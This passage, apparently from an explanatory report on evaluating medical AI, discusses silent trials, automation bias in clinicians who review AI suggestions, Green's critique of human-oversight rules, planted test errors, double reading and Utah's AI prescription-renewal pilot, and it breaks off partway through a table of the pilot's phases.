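The system then runs on every live case that fits a written rule. This can expose mistakes in how the developer chose past cases. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a tool for running models inside medical records, warns about exclusions that depend on later events. For example, a developer might have left out patients who later had surgery, but the live system can't exclude them because nobody knows yet who they will be.

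Hiding the outputs protects patients from an unproven system and keeps its predictions from influencing the outcomes used to test it. If surgeons see a model's predictions about which children will need surgery, a high score may lead to an operation that then seems to confirm the score. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing the opposite effect, in which successful models appeared to get worse because doctors acted on the warnings and changed the outcomes.

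Before looking at any results, the hospital has to choose a reference standard, which is what it will treat as the right answer. The radiologist's report can't be the standard if the hospital wants to know whether the system catches what she misses. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests a consensus of experts, additional tests or the patient's later outcome. The experts should also check some cases that both the radiologist and the system called clear. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency scans for bleeding in the skull. Adjudicators examined only the 385 that at least one of two radiologists or three algorithms had marked as positive, so the study counted a scan as healthy if all five missed a bleed.

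The hospital should also break the results down by factors such as age, sex and type of scanner, because the system can perform well on average and still fail for a particular group. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks as a core requirement of ethics review at this stage.

Finally, the hospital should write down what counts as a pass before the trial starts, because after months of work people will be tempted to call almost any result good enough. It might require that the system miss no more collapsed lungs than the radiologists do unaided, and that it return 99 per cent of its results within five minutes. The number of cases the trial needs depends on how rare the condition is.

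### A kidney model that failed on live patients

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The swelling goes away by itself in some children, but others have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors tell the two groups apart by repeating ultrasound scans for years, sometimes along with painful tests. The model was meant to predict from an early ultrasound which children had an obstruction.

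The team measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of obstructed kidneys the model catches against the share of unobstructed kidneys it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

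The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. Between August and December 2020, the team ran the model silently on 523 kidneys from new patients, and the AUC fell to 0.50. At the threshold the team had chosen to catch 90 per cent of obstructions, the model flagged every kidney.

The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42 per cent of obstructed kidneys, up from 36 per cent. The image format had also changed from JPEG to PNG.

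Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then converted the new images to JPEG, and the AUC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side. The paper's summary attributes the recovery to correcting all three problems, but these figures suggest that the file format caused nearly all of the drop. JPEG compression discards some detail and leaves faint traces, and the model had probably come to depend on those traces. A doctor looking at both kinds of image might not notice anything wrong.

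The team had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so that trial could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the model's AUC was 0.91.

A model with an AUC of 0.91 can still raise many false alarms. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 97 per cent of the obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46 per cent of the others. Only 75 of the 711 kidneys were obstructed, so about four in five flags were false.

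The results by subgroup also need careful interpretation. Kwong and colleagues report that the model caught more than 90 per cent of obstructions in every group. It caught all the obstructions among girls, but there were only six. The reference standard was also imperfect because it classed a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

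### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A silent trial can also help a hospital decide how to set up a system. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, tested a commercial product that looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray. The hospitals wanted it to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the reading queue and had to choose which findings should trigger this.

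In June and July 2024, the system ran silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested. Two months is too short to learn which of those patients had cancer, so the team also ran it on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. They then compared how often each finding appeared in the two groups.

| Findings that trigger priority | Share of known cancers caught | Share of referred X-rays moved forward |
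|---|---|---|
| 18, chosen by a statistical cut-off | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32, chosen with clinical judgement | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 of high clinical significance | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The 32 findings the clinicians chose catch almost as many cancers as the full list and move far fewer X-rays forward. But the clinicians chose them after seeing how common each finding was in these same two groups, so the 95.9 per cent is probably a little optimistic. A second silent period with the list fixed, like Kwong and colleagues' second trial, would have tested the list properly.

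Bramley and colleagues didn't establish which of the 13,802 referred patients had cancer. They assumed that 1 per cent did and calculated that 99.95 per cent of unflagged X-rays would be free of detectable cancer. At that rate, a system that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Their estimate of false alarms is more robust, as it barely changed when they varied the assumed rate between 0.5 and 2 per cent.

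The older X-rays also came only from patients whose original report had mentioned an abnormality, so the study can't show whether the system finds cancers that radiologists overlook. People from the system's supplier and from the company whose platform ran it helped write the study, which is another reason for an independent repeat.

### One name for several kinds of test

Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published a scoping review of silent trials in *Nature Health* in 2026. They found 75 trials in 16 countries, according to Campanella and colleagues. El Arab and colleagues say the review found that researchers differ widely in what they call these trials and what they report about them. Names in use include "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation".

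Tikhomirov says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures of little clinical value, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines yet, but CANAIRI, an international group that McCradden, London and colleagues introduced in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), is preparing some.

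Researchers disagree about who must not see the outputs during a silent test. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a "silent deployment" in which five nurses and five junior doctors at a Singapore hospital made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery, then typed their questions into a chatbot and read its answers. The chatbot could not influence the first decision, but a doctor who then read a worrying answer would have to decide whether to change her mind. In Amsterdam, a model's daily predictions about heart patients go into the health record. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes them as accessible for research and not used to guide care. A hospital that stores outputs this way needs to control who can open them.

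A hospital that reads about a successful silent trial should therefore check who could see the outputs, and when, before relying on the result.

### Why the radiologist's responsibility stays the same

If the system's outputs really are hidden during the trial, the radiologist has the same X-ray, time and authority as before. The system doesn't affect her decision, and nobody can fairly blame her for ignoring a suggestion she couldn't see. She is held to the same standard of care, and if she misses a collapsed lung, she can't use the software as a defense, because she never relied on it.

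The research team is responsible for running the trial safely, which includes protecting patients' data and keeping the outputs hidden. In August 2025 guidance for its ethics board, the University of Washington states that research at this stage must not affect anyone's treatment. This rule becomes harder to follow when the system finds something the doctor has missed.

### When the hidden system flags a missed danger

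Suppose that during the silent trial, the system flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray and records the warning in a log that the radiologist can't see. She reads the X-ray as clear, and the man goes home.

Algorithms sometimes flag bleeds that radiologists miss. In the study of emergency scans, adjudicators confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed. At least one algorithm had flagged each of those eight. The study was retrospective, so nobody could have used the flags at the time, but somebody might be able to in a silent trial.

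Whether anyone can act on an alarming flag during a silent test depends on who can read the log and whether it identifies patients. In Manchester, the team anonymised the results before analysing them, so an analyst who noticed one would not have known which patient it belonged to. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* notes that ethics committees often recommend fully anonymous research because it reduces the ethical burden on the researcher. But anonymity does nothing for the patient, and the hospital is responsible for choosing it. The choice is easier to defend when most flags are false and the disease develops over months than when a missed finding could kill the patient overnight.

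Suppose the log has names in it and a data analyst opens it that evening. He knows about the possible danger and can phone someone, so he meets both of the usual conditions for moral responsibility, at least for passing the warning on. But he shouldn't have to decide whether the lung has collapsed. *A Just Standard*, which discusses unexpected findings in brain research, argues that data scientists are unlikely to have the expertise to recognise abnormalities. It also warns that leaving the decision to individual researchers will lead to different outcomes in borderline cases.

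No clear legal rule covers this situation, but two cases suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume it can ignore the log. In *Darnley v Croydon* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held a hospital trust responsible after a receptionist gave a man with a head injury misleading information about the waiting time and he went home. The trust's duty covered what its non-medical staff told patients. In *Grimes v Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), researchers had measured lead dust in a family's home, and the mother alleged that they took months to tell her the readings were high. Maryland's highest court held that research of this kind can create a duty to the people in it, and sent the case back for trial. Neither case concerned AI, and a patient in a silent trial may never have agreed to take part in research.

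Ethics guidance doesn't settle whether researchers should report what the AI finds during silent testing. The University of Washington does not allow research at this stage to affect care, but its advice on consent refers researchers to separate rules on returning results if the AI will produce findings that a doctor could act on. Longo and colleagues list unexpected findings as something to review when developers work with old data, but not as a requirement for the silent stage.

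There are two main arguments against acting on a flag. The system is unproven, so its warnings could lead to needless worry and tests. Acting also changes the patient's treatment, which the trial was supposed to leave alone.

The first argument is weak when a doctor can check the original evidence. A doctor can take a second look at an X-ray without trusting the system, and it takes a few minutes. The second argument is more serious, but the researchers can lock the radiologist's first reading and the system's output before anyone intervenes, and still compare the two. They lose the chance to see what would have happened to that patient without help, but they can mark the case accordingly.

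Radiologists may also read less carefully if they know that someone is taking a second look at their disagreements with the system. The researchers can't easily remove this risk, but the hospital can reduce it by hiding the flags from radiologists and telling them that the check covers only some findings and some hours.

### What the protocol should settle beforehand

The protocol has to specify who reviews disagreements, how soon, and what they do next. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* offers one model from another kind of research. Software compared X-rays with the radiologists' reports, and a radiologist employed by the vendor checked the discrepancies and passed on those that seemed to matter to the hospitals' own radiologists for review. This saves the hospital work, but it lets the vendor decide which disagreements the hospital sees.

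Under the *Protocol of the Healthy Brain Study*, from the Netherlands, possible abnormalities in brain scans go to a committee. If the committee finds one clinically relevant, the participant's family doctor gets a letter. People who don't consent to this can't take part. A letter is suitable for reporting a slow-growing tumour, but a collapsed lung would have to be reported much faster.

The invented hospital could sort findings by how quickly they become dangerous.

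| What the system flags and the radiologist's report omits | Who looks again | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A danger within hours, such as a collapsed lung | A second radiologist on duty, within thirty minutes | If she agrees that it is there, she phones the treating doctor, who recalls the patient |
| A serious but slower condition, such as possible lung cancer | A hospital radiologist, once a week | If she agrees, she corrects the report and writes to the patient's doctor |
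| A prediction of future illness unrelated to the visit | Nobody, unless the patient agreed beforehand | The result stays in the research data |

The last row is different because the man came in about his chest and presumably wants to know about his lung, but he didn't ask for a forecast of his future health. In *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, doctors discussed systems that might find unexpected risks in a routine heart tracing. The study raises the patient's right not to know and the danger of turning an ordinary test into a screening programme without consent.

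The second radiologist should look at the X-ray and decide for herself. She is responsible for the cases that reach her, while the first radiologist remains responsible for the original reading. If the hospital provides no second reader at night, the protocol should include this. The hospital is responsible for that gap and should also tell the ethics board, which might reasonably refuse to approve a trial that records urgent warnings overnight when nobody is there to read them.

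If the second reader keeps confirming that the hospital's radiologists missed cases, the hospital should find out why, whether or not it buys the system.

### What a silent trial cannot show

Even a well-run silent trial tests the system alone, while the hospital will be using it together with a radiologist. Suppose that among 100 patients with collapsed lungs, the radiologist misses 10 without help and the system misses 15, including 4 that both miss. If she sees the suggestions, keeps her own correct findings and accepts every correct flag, she will miss only those 4. If she copies the system, she will miss 15, which is worse than having no system. If she rejects the correct flags for patients she missed and drops her own correct findings when the system disagrees, she will miss 21.

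The silent trial supplies all the numbers in this example except how many she will actually miss, which matters most. That number depends partly on automation bias and partly on how the hospital designs the review. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* leaves automation bias and overrides to later studies in which clinicians see the outputs.

*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial also can't directly show whether the system saves time or changes decisions. In Manchester, it could show which X-rays would move up the queue, but not whether patients would start treatment sooner or how much longer other patients would wait. *DEPLOYR* describes the ultimate test as the effect of using the model on clinical and operational outcomes. To measure that effect, the hospital has to let people see the suggestions.

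## Designing a review that can catch errors

In the second stage of the hospital's trial, the radiologist sees each suggestion from the system and must approve it before a patient goes home. The hospital has to set up her review so that she catches the system's mistakes instead of copying them.

### Why reviewers miss machine errors

Automation bias is the best-studied reason that reviewers miss a system's errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which drew on research from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained the bias by how people divide their attention. A busy reviewer looks less closely at whatever a machine seems to have dealt with already. A radiologist can then make an omission error, overlooking a collapsed lung because the system didn't flag it, or a commission error, treating a collapsed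 lung that isn't there because the system flagged it.

People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The loan officer could accept "unstable income" with one click, but checking it meant reading three years of bank statements. Developers who approve an AI agent's actions all day face similar pressure. Some reviewers see only the recommendation and a reason for it, so even with unlimited time they could judge only whether it sounds plausible, and wrong suggestions often sound plausible too.

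Errors are easier to miss when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer of a good AI system also looks for rare errors, since nearly everything she sees is fine.

Finally, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that reviewers may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. The radiologist can at least blame the software if she accepts a wrong suggestion, but not if she overrides a correct one.

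### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had all completed twenty hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the doctors the original recommendations and gave the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

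Other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the gap between the two groups on the three with errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, it got only about 62 per cent of the altered ones right. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather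 than believing bad advice.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023, found a much bigger effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the details. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

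Other studies found milder effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after getting AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1 per cent of 5,264 readings with AI and became less accurate in 0.6 per cent. But those are shares of all readings, and an accurate system makes few wrong suggestions, so a hospital also needs to know what its reviewers do when the system is wrong.

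### Whether the right to override improves accuracy

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people improve a prediction when they can change it. They asked 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. The participants saw a short profile of each pupil and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit the estimate as it was, and others could adjust it. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy.

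The predictions were off by 17.4 percentile points on average when participants couldn't adjust the estimates and by 18.0 when they could. Letting participants adjust the estimates made the predictions slightly worse but made participants more confident in them.

The participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping them, but they did not focus on the worst ones. They adjusted 64 per cent of the better estimates and 60 per cent of the worst quarter, where their changes were also smaller. A low agreement rate therefore does not prove that review is working.

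The participants had no information that the model lacked, and they received no feedback on their performance. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but little epistemic access. A radiologist who can see the X-ray and a loan officer who has time to read the statements are in a better position.

### A thousand suggestions, fifty of them wrong

Whether review reduces errors depends on the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer catches and the share of correct ones she overrides. Suppose the X-ray system suggests sending 1,000 patients home and is wrong about 50 of them. One radiologist catches 40 per cent of the wrong suggestions and another catches 80 per cent. Both override 2 per cent of the 950 correct ones, or 19 suggestions.

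| | Patients sent home wrongly | Patients kept back wrongly | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer who catches 40% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Reviewer who catches 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 |

The first radiologist prevents 20 errors but makes 19 new ones, so the hospital pays for fifty hours of her time, at three minutes per X-ray, and has one fewer error. The second radiologist reduces the total by 21 errors, or 42 per cent.

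Review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *p* is greater than *f* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of its correct suggestions that the reviewer overrides. In this example, the radiologist has to catch more than 38 per cent of the errors. That share rises as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 suggestions were wrong, the better radiologist would miss 2 of them and wrongly override about 20 correct ones, leaving about 22 errors instead of the 10 there would have been without her.

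This counts both kinds of error equally, which a hospital wouldn't do. A patient who stays unnecessarily may lose an evening, while one who goes home with a collapsed lung may die. If the hospital treats the second error as ten times as bad, the total harm is 500 units without review, 319 with the weaker radiologist and 119 with the stronger one, so even the weaker radiologist is worth having.

The two radiologists have nearly the same agreement rate. The weaker one accepts 96.1 per cent of the AI's suggestions and the stronger one 94.1 per cent, so a manager who watched only that rate could easily miss that the stronger one catches twice as many errors.

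### Green's case against oversight requirements

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that the policies have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override the tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, but they tend to do so by detaining people the tools recommended for release.

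Some policies ask for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the reviewer can override the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. Green replies that judges can already override these systems but do so badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

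The second flaw follows from the first. If policymakers believe that a reviewer will catch the errors, they approve systems that they would otherwise reject. The agency and the vendor can then praise the algorithm when it works and blame the reviewer when it doesn't. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief called the arrest sloppy investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Police leadership had chosen to use the system, but the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer.

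Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. There is no reason to use the score unless it may change some sentences, and the judges' discretion does not make it more accurate.

Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and reject it before the agency starts. Green does not want to remove people and let the algorithms run alone.

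### Whether better design answers Green

Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about the research. They call the results mixed, because human operators have caught machine errors in some settings and researchers are learning what helps. In one promising method, the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This makes decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

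Green also mentions a success at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors even though the county requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. The staff had also heard the callers' accounts, which they could compare with the algorithm's score.

The experiments mostly support Green's view of review as organisations often set it up. Twenty hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan, and the right to adjust an estimate did not help the participants in Switzerland. But the format of advice can affect how well people catch errors. As described below, radiologists followed wrong advice about 30 per cent of the time in one format and 80 per cent in another. Green accepts that better design can bring some improvement, so the disagreement is over how much.

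Better design does less to address the second flaw, that oversight rules can lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms or escape blame. Even a perfect reviewer can't fix a system that an agency should not be using, and her presence may make people less able to object to it. None of these experiments tests whether oversight rules have these effects. The evidence comes from cases such as Detroit, which show that the effects can occur but not how often.

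Green's demand for evidence is reasonable in either case, and the hospital can meet it. From its silent trial, the hospital has X-rays that it knows the system misread. It can mix these with ones the system read correctly, show them all with the system's suggestions to radiologists who never saw those patients, and count how many errors they catch. Errors should be about as rare as in real use, or the test will overstate how well the radiologists do. This makes the test slow, but without it the hospital doesn't know whether its radiologists catch closer to 40 or 80 per cent of the system's errors.

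### Judging before seeing the suggestion

The hospital could make the radiologist record her own reading before the suggestion appears. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order on 150 people in Spain with no special expertise. The participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. They also saw an assessment presented as coming from an AI system, which was wrong in the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2 per cent got it right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen it.

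The benefit mostly disappeared once the first group also saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers. Only 43.2 per cent then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent in the other group at the same step. A hospital that uses this method should therefore keep the first reading and send disagreements to somebody else, so that the radiologist can't simply replace her answer with the system's.

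Seeing the assessment first helped when it was correct. In the other two cases, 63.2 per cent of those who had seen it got both right, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who had not. For doctors, the order may matter less. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they got its opinion first or second. Neither arrangement was clearly better than AI alone.

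The main drawback is that the system saves the radiologist no time if she has to read every X-ray in full first. It serves only as a second check. The hospital could instead ask her for an independent first reading of a random tenth of the cases, which would also show whether her skills are declining.

### Separate evidence

Reviewers are more likely to notice an error if they can compare the suggestion with something. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points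 higher than the rest.

The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The doctors got both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The method is also risky because different language models can make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong recommendation would probably make a doctor trust it more.

Original evidence doesn't have this problem. The bank could show the loan officer the monthly deposits for the past three years next to the recommendation, and she would see that the same two months are empty every winter. This takes only some changes to the screen and perhaps a minute of reading. It doesn't help if the evidence is too complex for the reviewer to interpret, and that complexity may be why the bank bought the system.

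### Explanations

Explanations can persuade reviewers of wrong answers as well as right ones. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave them 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. Another saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw its step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

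Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it just gave an answer. The format still made a difference after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this.

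However, the reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting bad advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain diagnosis. With the list of five, they followed a wrong first suggestion 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from considering other answers. GPT-4's lists left out the right diagnosis in a fifth of cases. Offering a set of answers, as Sterz and colleagues describe, is much safer when the set almost always includes the right one.

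Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with help from a language model. When an answer came with a source that seemed to support it, they adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent without such a source. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent.

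Explanations also take time to read, and GPT-4's step-by-step answers were three times as long as its plain ones. Before adding explanations, a deployer should check how often its reviewers reject wrong suggestions with and without them. Asking reviewers whether they like the explanations isn't enough, because the radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful.

### Case limits and the authority to stop

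None of these experiments varied the number of cases per hour, so they don't show what the limit should be. They suggest that time alone is not enough. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, and wrong advice still misled them.

Limiting how many files a reviewer checks each day is expensive. The loan officer's ninety files take seven and a half hours at five minutes each. If she needs fifteen minutes to check a file properly, she can do thirty a day, and the bank needs three officers instead of one. The bank can test whether she needs that long by timing reviewers on files with known errors and seeing at what speed they start to miss more. It also has to decide what happens to the thirty-first file. Leaving it until morning makes the applicant wait longer, but expecting the officer to finish it that day would defeat the purpose of the limit.

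The evidence for giving reviewers the authority to stop a system comes mainly from cases where nobody had it. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

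Chiodo and colleagues think that reviewers who can only stop the system or let it continue are especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage. One advantage of stopping over correcting is that the reviewer only has to recognise that something is wrong and doesn't need to know the right answer. However, stopping causes delays, including when the alarm is false.

Small obstacles can also discourage reviewers from overriding the AI. If an override needs a written reason and a supervisor's signature while acceptance needs one click, a tired reviewer will accept the suggestion. The deployer could ask for a one-line reason for a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing isn't always easier.

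### Planted test errors

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The screener learns immediately whether she caught the fake. A hospital could do the same by putting an old X-ray of a confirmed collapsed lung into the queue, labeled as if the AI had suggested "clear".

Planting errors lets the hospital measure what share of them a radiologist catches, because it knows the total. This is otherwise hard to measure, since the hospital cannot count the errors that everybody missed. Out of twenty planted errors, a radiologist who catches 80 per cent would find about sixteen and one who catches 40 per cent about eight, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

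Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets once they became rare again. Those experiments tested volunteers on visual searches, so the method is less certain to help someone reviewing loan files or written diagnoses.

Twenty test cases per thousand add 2 per cent to the workload. A more serious problem is that radiologists who expect tricks may override correct suggestions more often. In the worked example, if that rate rose from 2 to 4 per cent, the better radiologist would leave 48 errors instead of 29. The hospital should therefore track both how often radiologists catch wrong suggestions and how often they override correct ones. It also needs a technical barrier to stop a planted X-ray from ending up in a real patient's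 record.

Radiologists should know in advance that the queue contains tests and what managers will do with the results. If a missed test leads to a reprimand, the radiologist is safest overriding the AI whenever she is in doubt. The tests also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. For example, nobody at the bank would have planted an error about a kiosk that closes in winter unless they already knew about the problem.

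### A second reader

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The hospital could do the same for discharges. Double reading may also affect how jurors judge a missed finding. The result depends on how the hospital handles disagreements between the two readers. The table below uses the same 1,000 suggestions as before and assumes that the two readers make their mistakes independently.

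| Who can override | Readers who each catch 40% | Readers who each catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 30 sent home wrongly + 19 kept back wrongly = 49 | 10 + 19 = 29 |
| Either of two readers | 18 + 38 = 56 | 2 + 38 = 40 |
| Two readers, only if both agree | 42 + 0 = 42 | 18 + 0 = 18 |

If either reader can override, fewer sick patients go home, but wrongful overrides double and total errors rise. If both have to agree, wrongful overrides almost disappear, but more sick patients go home than with one reader. A hospital mainly worried about collapsed lungs should let either reader override and accept that it will keep more healthy patients waiting.

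In practice, the readers' mistakes won't be fully independent. If both see the same wrong suggestion, both may believe it, and the second reader then adds much less than the table implies. The second reader should therefore read the X-ray without seeing the suggestion or the first reader's answer. Having two people read every X-ray doubles the work of review. Using the second reader only when the first disagrees with the system takes much less work, but then the second reader never sees the system's errors that the first reader accepted.

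The software can also be the second reader, checking the X-ray after a doctor has read it. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with this help. The software did not reduce the use of CT scans overall, but it changed which patients had them. Inexperienced doctors may be helped most by correct alerts and harmed most by wrong ones, so the hospital shouldn't leave the night shift to a junior doctor and the software.

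## Requiring approval of every suggestion: prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, physicians in Utah began approving or rejecting prescription renewals recommended by an AI system from Doctronic, a New York start-up. State officials describe the pilot as the first in the country to let AI take part legally in such decisions, according to Medical Economics (2026). Utah has published the contract, some results and its correspondence with doctors who wanted the pilot stopped.

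Doctronic both develops and deploys the system, and it employs or contracts the physicians who review it. Unlike the radiologist in the invented hospital, these physicians cannot criticise the software without criticising the company they work for.

### How the system handles a request

Suppose a man in rural Utah takes metformin for diabetes, has no refills left and can't see a doctor for six weeks. He creates a free Doctronic account, proves his identity through an outside service and photographs his pill bottle. The system reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions pharmacies have filled.

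It then asks him what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects he has had and what else he takes. It also asks about allergies, recent changes in his health and any lab tests he should have had. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the records conflict, it passes the case to a physician. He can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

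The system can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid painkiller. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system can renew 192 drugs. Many are routine, such as statins, but the original list also included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

### The three phases in the signed agreement

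The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, it is the final text. The office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed the twelve-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. Doctronic's proposal, attached as Schedule B, sets out three phases.

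| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | The decision itself |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the prescription has gone out | Only what the patient has not yet taken |
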